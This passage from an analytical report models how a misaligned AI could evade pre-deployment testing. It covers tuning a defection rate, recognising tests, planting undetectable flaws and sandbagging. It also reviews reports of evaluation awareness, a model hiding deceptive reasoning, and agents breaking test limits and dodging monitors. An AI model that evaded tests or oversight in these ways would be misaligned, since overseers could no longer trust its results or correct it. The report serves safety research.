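Dividing both sides by (1 − p)^999 leaves 1 − p = 1000p, so p is 1/1001, or about 1 in 1,000.

At this rate the misaligned system passes all the tests with probability (1000/1001)^1000, or 37 percent. Since an aligned system always passes, the probability that a system with a clean record is misaligned is 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or about 27 percent. A misaligned system that passes then defects about 10 times in use. Allowing for the chance that the system is aligned, the company should expect 2.7 defections, more than 600 times as many as with the fixed rate of 1 percent. The two cases have the same test results and differ only in the response model.

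Testing is itself a barrier, so an assessor can also estimate the effect of more testing. Suppose the assessor has correctly estimated the defection rate as 1/1001 and assumes it will stay the same if the company runs 10,000 tests instead of 1,000. The assessor predicts that a misaligned system's chance of passing will fall from 37 percent to about 0.005 percent, cutting the expected number of defections by a factor of about 8,000. But with 10,000 tests, the system does best by lowering its defection rate to 1/10,001. It then still passes 37 percent of the time and defects about once in use instead of 10 times, so the expected number of defections falls by a factor of only about 10.

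The real reduction is therefore tenfold. That is well worth having, but it comes entirely from making the system more cautious, because the chance of catching it hardly changes. It also lasts only as long as the testing does. If the results reassured the company enough to cut the next version's tests to 100, the best defection rate would rise to 1/101. A frequency measured in tests describes how a strategic system behaves under one testing policy, and an analyst who enters it in a fault tree as a fixed probability assumes that changing the policy would not change the frequency.

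### What deployment is worth to the system

The value of u makes a surprisingly large difference. For any u, the same calculation gives

p = (1 − 1001u) / [1001 × (1 − u)]

This falls to zero when u reaches 1/1001. Above that point the formula gives a negative number, and the system does best never to defect. If a system that always complies raises p by a tiny amount ε, it gains ε × (1 − u) on each use, but it also has 1,000 chances to fail a test and so loses about 1000 × ε × u. The loss outweighs the gain when compliance is worth more than 1/1001 of what defection is worth.

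Chen and colleagues focus on the opposite case, in which u is negative and the system would rather not be used than comply. The table compares slightly negative, zero and slightly positive values of u, using the company's original 1,000 tests.

| Value of complying, if defecting is worth 1 | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in use, if it passes |
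|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 0.0018% | about 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

When u is −0.01, the system has so little to gain from behaving well that it takes large risks and almost always gets caught. Chen and colleagues prove that a company can bring the probability of detecting such a system as close to 1 as it likes by running more tests. When u is 0.001, the company learns nothing about the system's aims from the tests, but it can use them to predict the system's behaviour perfectly, because the system also complies in use. The system would stop complying if it found out that the tests were over.

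A difference in u of about one hundredth of the value of a defection can change the probability of misalignment from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 2. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring an AI system's preferences that precisely. The clean record does not help either, because a system with any of these values of u can produce one.

### When the system can recognise a test

These results depend on the system being unable to tell tests from real use. If it can always tell, a misaligned system complies in all 1,000 tests and defects in all 10,000 uses. A clean record is therefore no evidence about its aims, and the odds of misalignment stay at 50:50. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode.

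Running a million tests would not help. According to Kaur, the value of a clean result depends on how much more often the testing procedure would elicit harmful behaviour from a dangerous system than from a safe one, and here it elicits none from either. Kaur adds that if a system follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more about its aims than that policy does. Current models sometimes recognise tests, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may be aware of a test without ever mentioning it.

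A more realistic system could sometimes tell whether it was being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simple version, also taken from Chen and colleagues, in which each task contains either proof of whether it is real or no clue. The misaligned system complies when it has proof of a test and defects when it has proof of real use. When it has no clue, its best choice depends on whether proof appears more often in tests or in real use.

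Suppose first that nothing in a test reveals that it is a test, but one real task in 2,000 contains something no tester could have supplied, such as a genuine confidential file. Let u be 0 again. With 1,000 tests, the formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix gives a best defection rate of about 1 in 2,000 on tasks without a clue, and the company catches the system 39 percent of the time. With 2,000 tests, the system's best strategy is to defect only when it has proof that a task is real, so the company never catches it. The extra tests still reduce a misaligned system's expected number of defections from about 6 to 5. Running more than 2,000 tests neither reduces that number further nor helps the company catch the system.

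Suppose instead that real tasks never contain proof, but all except one in 2,000 tests contain a clue that they are tests. A task without a clue is very likely to be real, so the system defects on every such task. With 1,000 tests, the company again catches it 39 percent of the time, and a system that passes defects in all 10,000 uses. Extra tests help in this case, though, and running 1,500 raises the chance of catching the system to 53 percent.

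Two systems with the same chance of passing 1,000 tests can differ greatly in how much harm they do afterwards and how they respond to more testing. Chen and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for systems that would rather stay out of use than comply. If everything such a system might observe in use has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test, a developer that runs enough tests will almost certainly catch it. Developers therefore have a reason to include the most convincing signs of real use in their tests, or to limit real use to tasks they can imitate in tests.

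A developer might not be able to make a system forget its earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues consider whether the developer could instead keep the system uncertain about which task is real by choosing the number of tests at random. If every number from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, a system that loses by complying does best to defect on the first task, which has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being real. But the developer must be willing to deploy the system untested if it draws zero, and a developer that thought misalignment likely would be tempted to draw again. Chen and colleagues prove that unless the developer can commit to the rule, testing a system that remembers leaves the developer no better off than deciding without any tests.

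### Harm that the testers miss

The model has also assumed that testers notice every defection. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the system another option, which they call pretending. A system that pretends advances its aims as far as it can without any risk of detection, for instance by planting a flaw too subtle for the testers to find. Pretending is worth less to the system than open defection but more than honest compliance, and testers can't tell it from compliance, so a misaligned system never complies honestly.

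The earlier formula still applies, with the value of pretending in place of u. If pretending is worth more than 1/1001 of an open defection, the system pretends on every task and passes every test. If it is worth one hundredth of an open defection, then over 10,000 uses it is worth as much to the system as 100 open defections. Without this option, the system's best plan would have an expected value of only 3.7. Adding tests makes no difference, but if the testers learned to find the subtler flaws, the system would have to switch to something even harder to detect and presumably less useful to it.

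Aligned systems make mistakes too, so the company's strict rule can reject them. An aligned system that accidentally writes vulnerable code once in 1,000 tasks would fail the company's tests 63 percent of the time. The company could tolerate a small share of failures, but a misaligned system can exploit this. Chen and colleagues find that under such a rule, with many tests, the misaligned system's best defection rate is just below the rate the company tolerates, provided that it doesn't lose too much by complying the rest of the time.

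### How far to trust the model

Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying the model's results to reality. For example, they caution against concluding from the version with indistinguishable tests that enough tests could make the harm from a misaligned system as small as one likes. That conclusion fails if the system can do harm that the testers overlook or can sometimes be certain that it is in use. They present all the versions as basic illustrations and say future work should replace them with models of particular applications.

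Richer models will be hard to solve. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 problems in which a decision maker forgets what it knew, some of them about testing AI agents in simulation. Finding the best strategy in such problems is computationally hard in general, and a leading commercial solver could handle only tiny examples. Other algorithms handled much larger problems, but they guarantee only a strategy that no small change would improve. A real AI system might not find its best strategy either, so it could defect more or less often than the model predicts.

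Kovařík and colleagues also discuss several reasons for giving the subject less attention. They set aside the view that serious harm from AI is too remote to worry about, since it would be a reason not to prioritise AI testing of any kind. Another view is that researchers should wait for stronger evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they hide their aims to pursue them later. Kovařík and colleagues reply that scheming might go unnoticed and that solutions could take a long time to develop. The model supports the first part of this reply, since a misaligned system that recognises every test never misbehaves during testing.

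Others expect robust testing to be easy, either because companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use or because interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, will expose any deception. Kovařík and colleagues treat both claims as guesses about future methods, which researchers should develop and try out. They grant that interpretability tools may be harder to fool than ordinary tests, but a system could try to fool those as well. It may not always be possible to make tests look real. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks the institute's testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. A well-informed model could therefore suspect a test from the nature of the task, however realistic the details.

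The opposite objection is that testing will stop working altogether on superintelligent systems, so research on it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive. One of them is more pessimistic in a follow-up essay, *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, arguing that more intelligent agents adjust their behaviour to more features of their situation and that an accurate test has to reproduce all of those features. The example with proof in one real task out of 2,000 supports this worry, since even that small a difference between tests and use let the system escape detection. However, the system had to behave well on all the other tasks while it waited. This is less reassuring if the proof appears mainly in high-stakes tasks, because the tasks on which the system behaves well would then be mostly low-stakes.

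### What tests can still establish

Even a system that recognises every test can't fake an ability it doesn't have, such as breaking into a well-protected server. Kovařík and colleagues therefore accept that tests can set a lower limit on a system's capabilities. Tests can't set an upper limit, because the system may deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging). Kaur shows that finding a dangerous output can be much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a testing procedure would wrongly report a dangerous output one time in 100, a single reproduced report makes the odds that the system can produce that output 100 times higher. If the output is rare, failing to find it barely changes those odds, however many prompts the testers try.

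Tests can also measure honest errors, such as misread instructions, if the test tasks resemble those in use. Kaur's statistics assume roughly independent trials with a fixed failure rate, which is a reasonable assumption for errors like these. A system that fails on 1 percent of tasks has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If it fails on one task in 100,000, the same standard requires about 300,000 tests. Kaur finds existing test suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

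An analyst can therefore use test counts for a basic event such as "the system writes vulnerable code by mistake". Deliberately vulnerable code needs a separate basic event. Its probability depends on the analyst's assumptions about what the system gains from deployment, which tests it can recognise and what harm the testers would miss. The analyst must recalculate this probability whenever the testing policy changes.

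## How far do human attackers and AI systems adapt in practice?

The error in a fixed-probability ranking depends on how often attackers change their plans when a defence changes. For human attackers, there are decades of records from research on terrorism and ordinary crime, and the findings in the two fields are rather different.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Until then, there had been more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) cites an estimate that the number dropped immediately and permanently by almost 11 a quarter.

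Anyone who counted only hijackings would have called the detectors a triumph. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at other kinds of attack as well. They took quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. They combined this with a variable that switches on when a policy begins. In simplified form, the equation for hijackings is

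hijackings this quarter = constant + effect of recent attacks of all types + d × D

where D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards. The number d is then the change that the earlier attacks don't explain. Similar equations give the change in assassinations, kidnappings and so on.

According to Sandler's account of the results, the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. But Enders and Sandler also found that diplomatic incidents fell.

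If one counts only hijackings, other hostage-takings and assassinations, hijackings fell by 14 a quarter and the other two kinds of attack rose by about 19 in total. The detectors still reduced harm overall if an average hijacking caused more than 19/14, or about 1.4, times as much harm as an average attack of the kinds that replaced it, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether it did.

The United States strengthened security at its embassies in October 1976. Sandler reports that attacks on US diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected compounds increased. He considers this a change for the worse because the new attacks harmed society more than the ones the fortifications prevented.

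These estimates are weak because there was no comparison group of airports without detectors, and the data include only about 20 quarters from before 1973. Anything else that changed at about the same time could have affected the result. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 7. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in the total was not. This doesn't prove that the total stayed the same, and the five studies are not fully independent, because four of them used data from the same two decades.

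Other studies have found more mixed results. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, used a different database and looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found that some alternative attacks, targets and weapons became more common and others less common. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that people were less likely to attempt new hijackings once metal detectors and checkpoints had made arrest more certain. These measures seem to have deterred some people, but data on hijackings alone can't show whether those people gave up or did something else.

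### Moving to another place or another time

Attackers can also move to other countries. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, used records of more than 12,000 incidents from 1968 to 2003 to test whether terrorism moved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially for attacks on American targets. Attacks with American casualties also shifted from rich countries to poor ones. They found no general shift of that kind, though many people had expected one because rich countries could afford better security.

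It is hard to say how much of this was displacement. The data cover only about two years after the attacks, and the United States had meanwhile invaded Afghanistan, which gave people in the region new reasons to attack Americans. Rich countries also had so little transnational terrorism in 2001 that there was little to displace. Enders and Sandler (2005) add that an attacker who values a target highly enough may keep attacking it however good its security becomes. Neither displacement nor deterrence would then occur, and fixed probabilities of attack would work well.

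There is some evidence that attackers also adapt their timing. Sandler reports that terrorism increased just after the United States bombed Libya in 1986 and returned to its old level within months. He thinks that terrorists carried out planned attacks early to protest against the raid, and that a lull followed while they replaced what they had used. An analyst who looked only at the lull would have thought the raid had reduced terrorism.

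### What most offenders do

Criminologists have studied displacement far more often, in evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and changes to the layout of public places. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that could show whether crime had moved. They also looked for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places or categories that the measure was not meant to protect.

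The table gives the results reported in *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. There are far more checks than evaluations because many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement.

| Where crime might have moved | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another kind of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
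| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All checks | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the checks, and unintended benefits were just as common. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of any displacement to another place with the original gain. On average the displacement was smaller, so the measures still had a net benefit.

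These percentages show how often displacement occurred, not how much crime moved. Two reviewers judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Displacement is also easy to miss, because offenders may move to a district the evaluators have no data on or switch to a crime victims seldom report. Nearly half the checks were for movement to other places, while only 14 percent were for a change of tactic or time, the changes that would probably matter most with an AI system.

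Many offenders don't move to another target when security improves. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether they do depends mainly on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether a suitable opportunity is close at hand. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign that offenders had turned to bank robbery. Career criminals are more likely to look for new opportunities and learn new skills, but even they need time to do it.

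This partly reconciles the two bodies of evidence. Members of a terrorist organisation have a lasting aim and can plan and train for more than one kind of attack. Many ordinary offenders take an easy opportunity and give up if it disappears. Displacement among people is therefore real but often partial, and it seems to be greatest among the most committed. Diffusion means that a fixed-probability ranking can also undervalue a defence. If a better lock on one building also discourages burglars from trying its neighbours, b falls along with q, and the lock is worth more than its FV implies.

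An AI system might resemble either group. One that pursues a lasting aim, can write code in any common language and can try many approaches with little effort has few of a shoplifter's limitations. But a model that takes a forbidden shortcut only because it comes across one may be more like the shoplifter. Comparison with people can't show which description fits, so that evidence has to come from studies of AI models.

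### Do models notice that they are being tested?

Displacement requires an AI model to move to another route because somebody has strengthened the one it would have taken. This is easy to confuse with noticing tests and other defences, or with misbehaving, but a model can do both without its probabilities changing when a barrier changes.

Good evidence supports the first claim. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was told that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers deliberately, then noted that this looked like a test of its ethics. It gave the correct answers.

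Reported rates of evaluation awareness are high for the newest models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29 percent of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests. That figure comes from evidence about the model's internal workings, which can reveal awareness that doesn't appear in its written output. Because the tests and methods differ, one can't conclude that Astra has the higher rate of evaluation awareness.

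A model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to its actual reasoning. OpenAI uses the word metagaming for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and measures it by having another model read Astra's written reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may be doing more of its reasoning without writing it down, because it gets better results than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking benchmark while writing far less. If so, a fall in measured metagaming might mean only that the model writes less of it down. The worry is reasonable, although a model may also write less because it has become more efficient.

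### Does noticing a test change what they do?

To find out, researchers have to change what a model believes about being tested while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes such an experiment on a purpose-built model that tends to produce a particular marker when its situation looks like a test. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

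This shows that a belief about testing can control a model's behaviour almost completely. But researchers built this model to study that link, which may be weaker in ordinary models.

Anthropic has tried something similar on one of its ordinary models, Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns that go with evaluation awareness and ran the behavioural tests again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to help with misuse, but other results changed little. Anthropic judged the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour to be about as low as its predecessor's.

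The increase has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it thinks it is being checked, in which case its test results make it look better behaved than it is. Or it may treat an artificial-looking request as a sign of bad intent, in which case suppressing that suspicion would make it easier to fool, both in tests and in real use. Mowshowitz also points out that the suppression reduced the awareness the model expressed more than the awareness it did not express. The modest change could therefore understate the effect of removing the awareness completely.

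In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports hints that the model recognizes when it is being evaluated, and a tendency to reason about how graders will mark its output. Anthropic says these appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects", but considers them worth watching. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being evaluated. It also raises the concern that the grading models came mostly from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper accepts that this does not show Opus 4.8 to be unsafe.

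So far, experiments have found that noticing a test has a small effect on ordinary models. This is far from the extreme case of a system that behaves perfectly in every test and does as it likes afterwards. The effect was on whether a model misbehaves, and none of these experiments recorded a change in the route it takes.

### Agents that went beyond their task

The second claim became hard to dispute in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, more than to steal the answers.

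Because the agents were in contact with one another during one episode, 700 out of 1,200 is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones, and it does not mean that an agent has a 58 percent chance of doing this. The motive is still informative, because wanting a good score was enough to take these agents outside the limits of the test, without any hidden plan for after deployment.

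OpenAI later built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested both models and got a different result. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of the institute's runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3 percent.

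| Share of runs in which the model attacked or went beyond its authorised targets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The models ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The tasks, the safeguards and probably the versions of Astra differed, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But an analyst seeking a single probability for the basic event "the agent exceeds its authority" could choose any figure from 0 to 48 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh these results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

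Neither test shows that a model responded to a stronger defence, because both compare one model with another. To measure displacement, the testers would have to compare the same model's choices before and after a change to one barrier. Forkast reports that the institute saw signs that Sol anticipated how people might monitor it and took steps to avoid the checks. This comes closer to showing displacement, because it suggests that the model took at least some defences into account when it acted.

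### Are the failures coherent?

There is also evidence that points the other way. If AI failures are mostly scattered mistakes, a fixed probability may describe them well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how scattered they are. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

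Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the inconsistent part. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures show no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors were more incoherent on problems where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each problem into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although both groups got about the same share right. The greater difficulty of long problems therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

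The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several of their answers reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on long and difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

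If they are right, the fixed probabilities behind the standard ranking are easier to defend. When an agent makes mistakes because it loses track of long tasks, improving one safeguard will not cause it to make mistakes elsewhere. An analyst would still need separate failure rates for short and long tasks, but engineers already do much the same for pumps that run under different loads.

The measure has a limitation that matters here, however. Score each run as 1 if the model does what it should and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of failure. The average score is 1 − p, which is p short of the target, so

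bias² = p²

variance = p × (1 − p)

The squared bias and the variance add up to p, so error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/p, or 1 − p. Hägele and colleagues use this squared-error form for their programming tasks. The misaligned coding assistant from the evaluation game did best to write vulnerable code at random on one task in 1,001, so its error-incoherence would be 0.999. By this measure its failures are almost entirely noise, yet it chose the rate deliberately and cut it to a tenth when the company ran ten times as many tests.

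Conversely, a model can fail consistently without having any aim. If it misreads a certain kind of date every time, its error-incoherence on questions with such dates is 0. The choice of response model should depend on whether failures change when the defences do, and the scatter of failures under constant conditions is only a rough clue to that.

The study's questions also gave the models little reason to hide anything, and stronger models have since replaced all the ones it tested. The Hugging Face incident doesn't look like many unrelated slips, either, since hundreds of agents took part in the same attack. Hägele and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that every failure is strategic, but their result doesn't rule out that some are.

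### Do models change route because one is blocked?

The third claim has the least direct support. Anthropic's experiment changed what the model believed about being tested, and OpenAI's test compared two models. Neither measured how strengthening one barrier, while leaving another unchanged, affected the number of attempts on each.

The nearest evidence comes from training. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs of it while keeping the behaviour. This is a kind of displacement to where developers weren't watching, but the model didn't have to plan it, because training reinforces behaviour that is rewarded and discourages it only when it is penalised, so undetected behaviour persists.

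Evolution produces the same effect in organisms that don't plan. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast replication in digital organisms by checking for it during tests. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except during the tests. Some weeds have come to look like the crops around them because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't.

The three-route example shows how strong such selection can be. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a system and discards any that a barrier stops in testing. Each harmful version always uses the same route, and the routes are used in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each route's share of the harmful survivors then equals its share of the risk under the assessor's fixed weights, so 22 percent of them use route B. If the developer cuts barrier A's failure probability from 0.20 to 0.02, only a tenth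 as many versions survive by route A, and route B's share of the harmful survivors rises to 68 percent even though no version has changed its behavior.

Displacement by selection is a serious problem mainly when training often produces harmful versions. If all versions are harmful and the developer keeps training until one passes, the chance of deploying a version that uses route B rises from 22 to 68 percent. If half the versions are harmless and always pass, the chance rises only from 3.1 to 3.4 percent, because harmless versions replace most of the discarded ones.

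An agent that keeps trying can also appear to adapt. For example, an agent might make up to ten independent tries, each time picking one of the three routes at random, regardless of the defences. Improving barrier A lowers this agent's overall success rate from 73 to 48 percent, a reduction of 34 percent, although the same improvement cuts the success rate of a single try by 49 percent. Route B's share of the successes rises from 32 to 63 percent. Someone reading the incident reports would see attacks moving from A to B, even though the agent still picks routes at random.

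An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give one model a task with several forbidden shortcuts, each behind its own barrier, and tell it how strong each barrier is. They would strengthen one barrier in half the runs, without training the model further between runs, so that selection could not explain a change in its choices. To rule out persistence, they would record only the first shortcut the model tries in each run. In a further set of runs, they could strengthen the barrier without telling the model, to check that any change comes from what it knows about the defences.

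If the model followed the quantal response rule with λ = 10, improving barrier A would raise route B's share of first tries from 27 to 54 percent. With fixed weights, the share would stay at 27 percent. A 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5 percent significance level would require about 65 attempts in each group. But if the model tries a forbidden shortcut in only one run in a hundred, getting that many attempts would take about 6,500 runs per group.

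## Do existing AI risk models allow for adaptation?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, analysts have to make assumptions about how attackers and AI systems respond to defences. Much of the quantitative work concerns people who misuse AI, especially for cyberattacks, rather than AI systems with aims of their own. These attackers are strategic too, so the same problem applies to models of the risk they pose.

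### Attackers who respond to AI but not to defences

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps. Analysts choose scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack, and break each one into parts they can estimate. They estimate the risk without AI, and choose benchmarks (standard tests of what an AI model can do) that are relevant to each part. Experts then judge how much an AI model of a given ability would help the attacker, and the analysts combine the answers. For one misuse scenario,

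expected annual harm = N × f × p × h

where N is the number of attackers, f the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it does, so p is a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Each factor is the chance of success at one step, given success at the steps before it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The steps in each attack came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates on their own and revised them after a discussion. A typical question asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a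 step if a certain benchmark task were the hardest its AI model could do. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

Each expert gave a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer, then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating these draws many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range for the expected harm that reflects how unsure the experts are about the inputs. Even a very wide range doesn't allow for adaptation, because when an analyst lowers p₂ to represent a better defence, the simulation still draws every other quantity from its old distribution.

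These risk models include one kind of adaptation. The experts had to consider whether better AI would attract attackers with less skill or let each attacker make more attempts, so the number of attackers (N) and the number of attempts per attacker (f) change with the ability of the AI. But N and f don't change with the chance of success (p). Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between N and p, although one would expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work.

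Adaptation by attackers could change a defence's priority. Suppose that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and 2 percent of attempts succeed, giving 20 successful attacks. A defence that halves the success rate would prevent 10 of them if the attackers did not adapt. If half the attackers also give up because the attack is no longer worthwhile, it prevents 15. But if all 100 switch to another kind of attack that succeeds 1.5 percent of the time and does as much harm, it prevents only 5. An analysis covering only the original kind of attack would then show attacks falling to zero.

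Experts found the quantities that matter most for adaptation the hardest to estimate. In the cyber study, they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. The simulated experts' success probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates for the other quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities can't exceed 1, whereas the other quantities have no upper limit, which may explain part of the difference.

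The method also has a natural place to model how attackers respond to defenses. When an attacker can use any of several techniques but trying one rules out the rest, analysts combine them with what Murray and colleagues call a CHOICE gate. For instance, an attacker might take stolen data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but would risk exposure by trying both. If the analyst gives the two techniques fixed weights, the insider's weight stays the same when defenders block the network route, whereas it can rise if the analyst assumes the attacker picks the better option.

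Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers change quickly. They describe how the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, now increasingly only steals it. They conclude that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing their risk models. They leave out how defenders might react to AI-assisted attacks because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster.

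Another omission is the safeguards on AI models. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full use of a model's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that as safeguards improve, analysts could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Halving that probability would then halve the risk. But attackers can use modified open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so better safeguards on one company's product may lead them to switch to those. The factor should therefore be the probability that an attacker gains access to any AI model capable enough for the attack.

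Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative questions such as which risks deserve priority. That is sensible if the estimates are all off by a similar factor, since this wouldn't change the ranking. But displacement affects the estimates unevenly, because it depends on which alternatives each group of attackers has.

### Learning from evidence and responding to defences

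*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a more flexible kind of risk model, the Bayesian network, to judge when AI makes cyber risk intolerable. Each node represents something uncertain, such as the quality of malicious code that an AI model can write. Arrows run from each node to the ones it influences. Each node also has a table that gives the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Murray and colleagues use a simple Bayesian network to combine their estimates.

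Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to fault trees partly because a fault tree's static structure makes it hard to keep up with adaptive AI systems. When a new test result or incident report arrives, a computer can revise every related probability in the network. This is an advantage, but it only updates the analyst's beliefs and doesn't allow for a strategic system changing its behavior.

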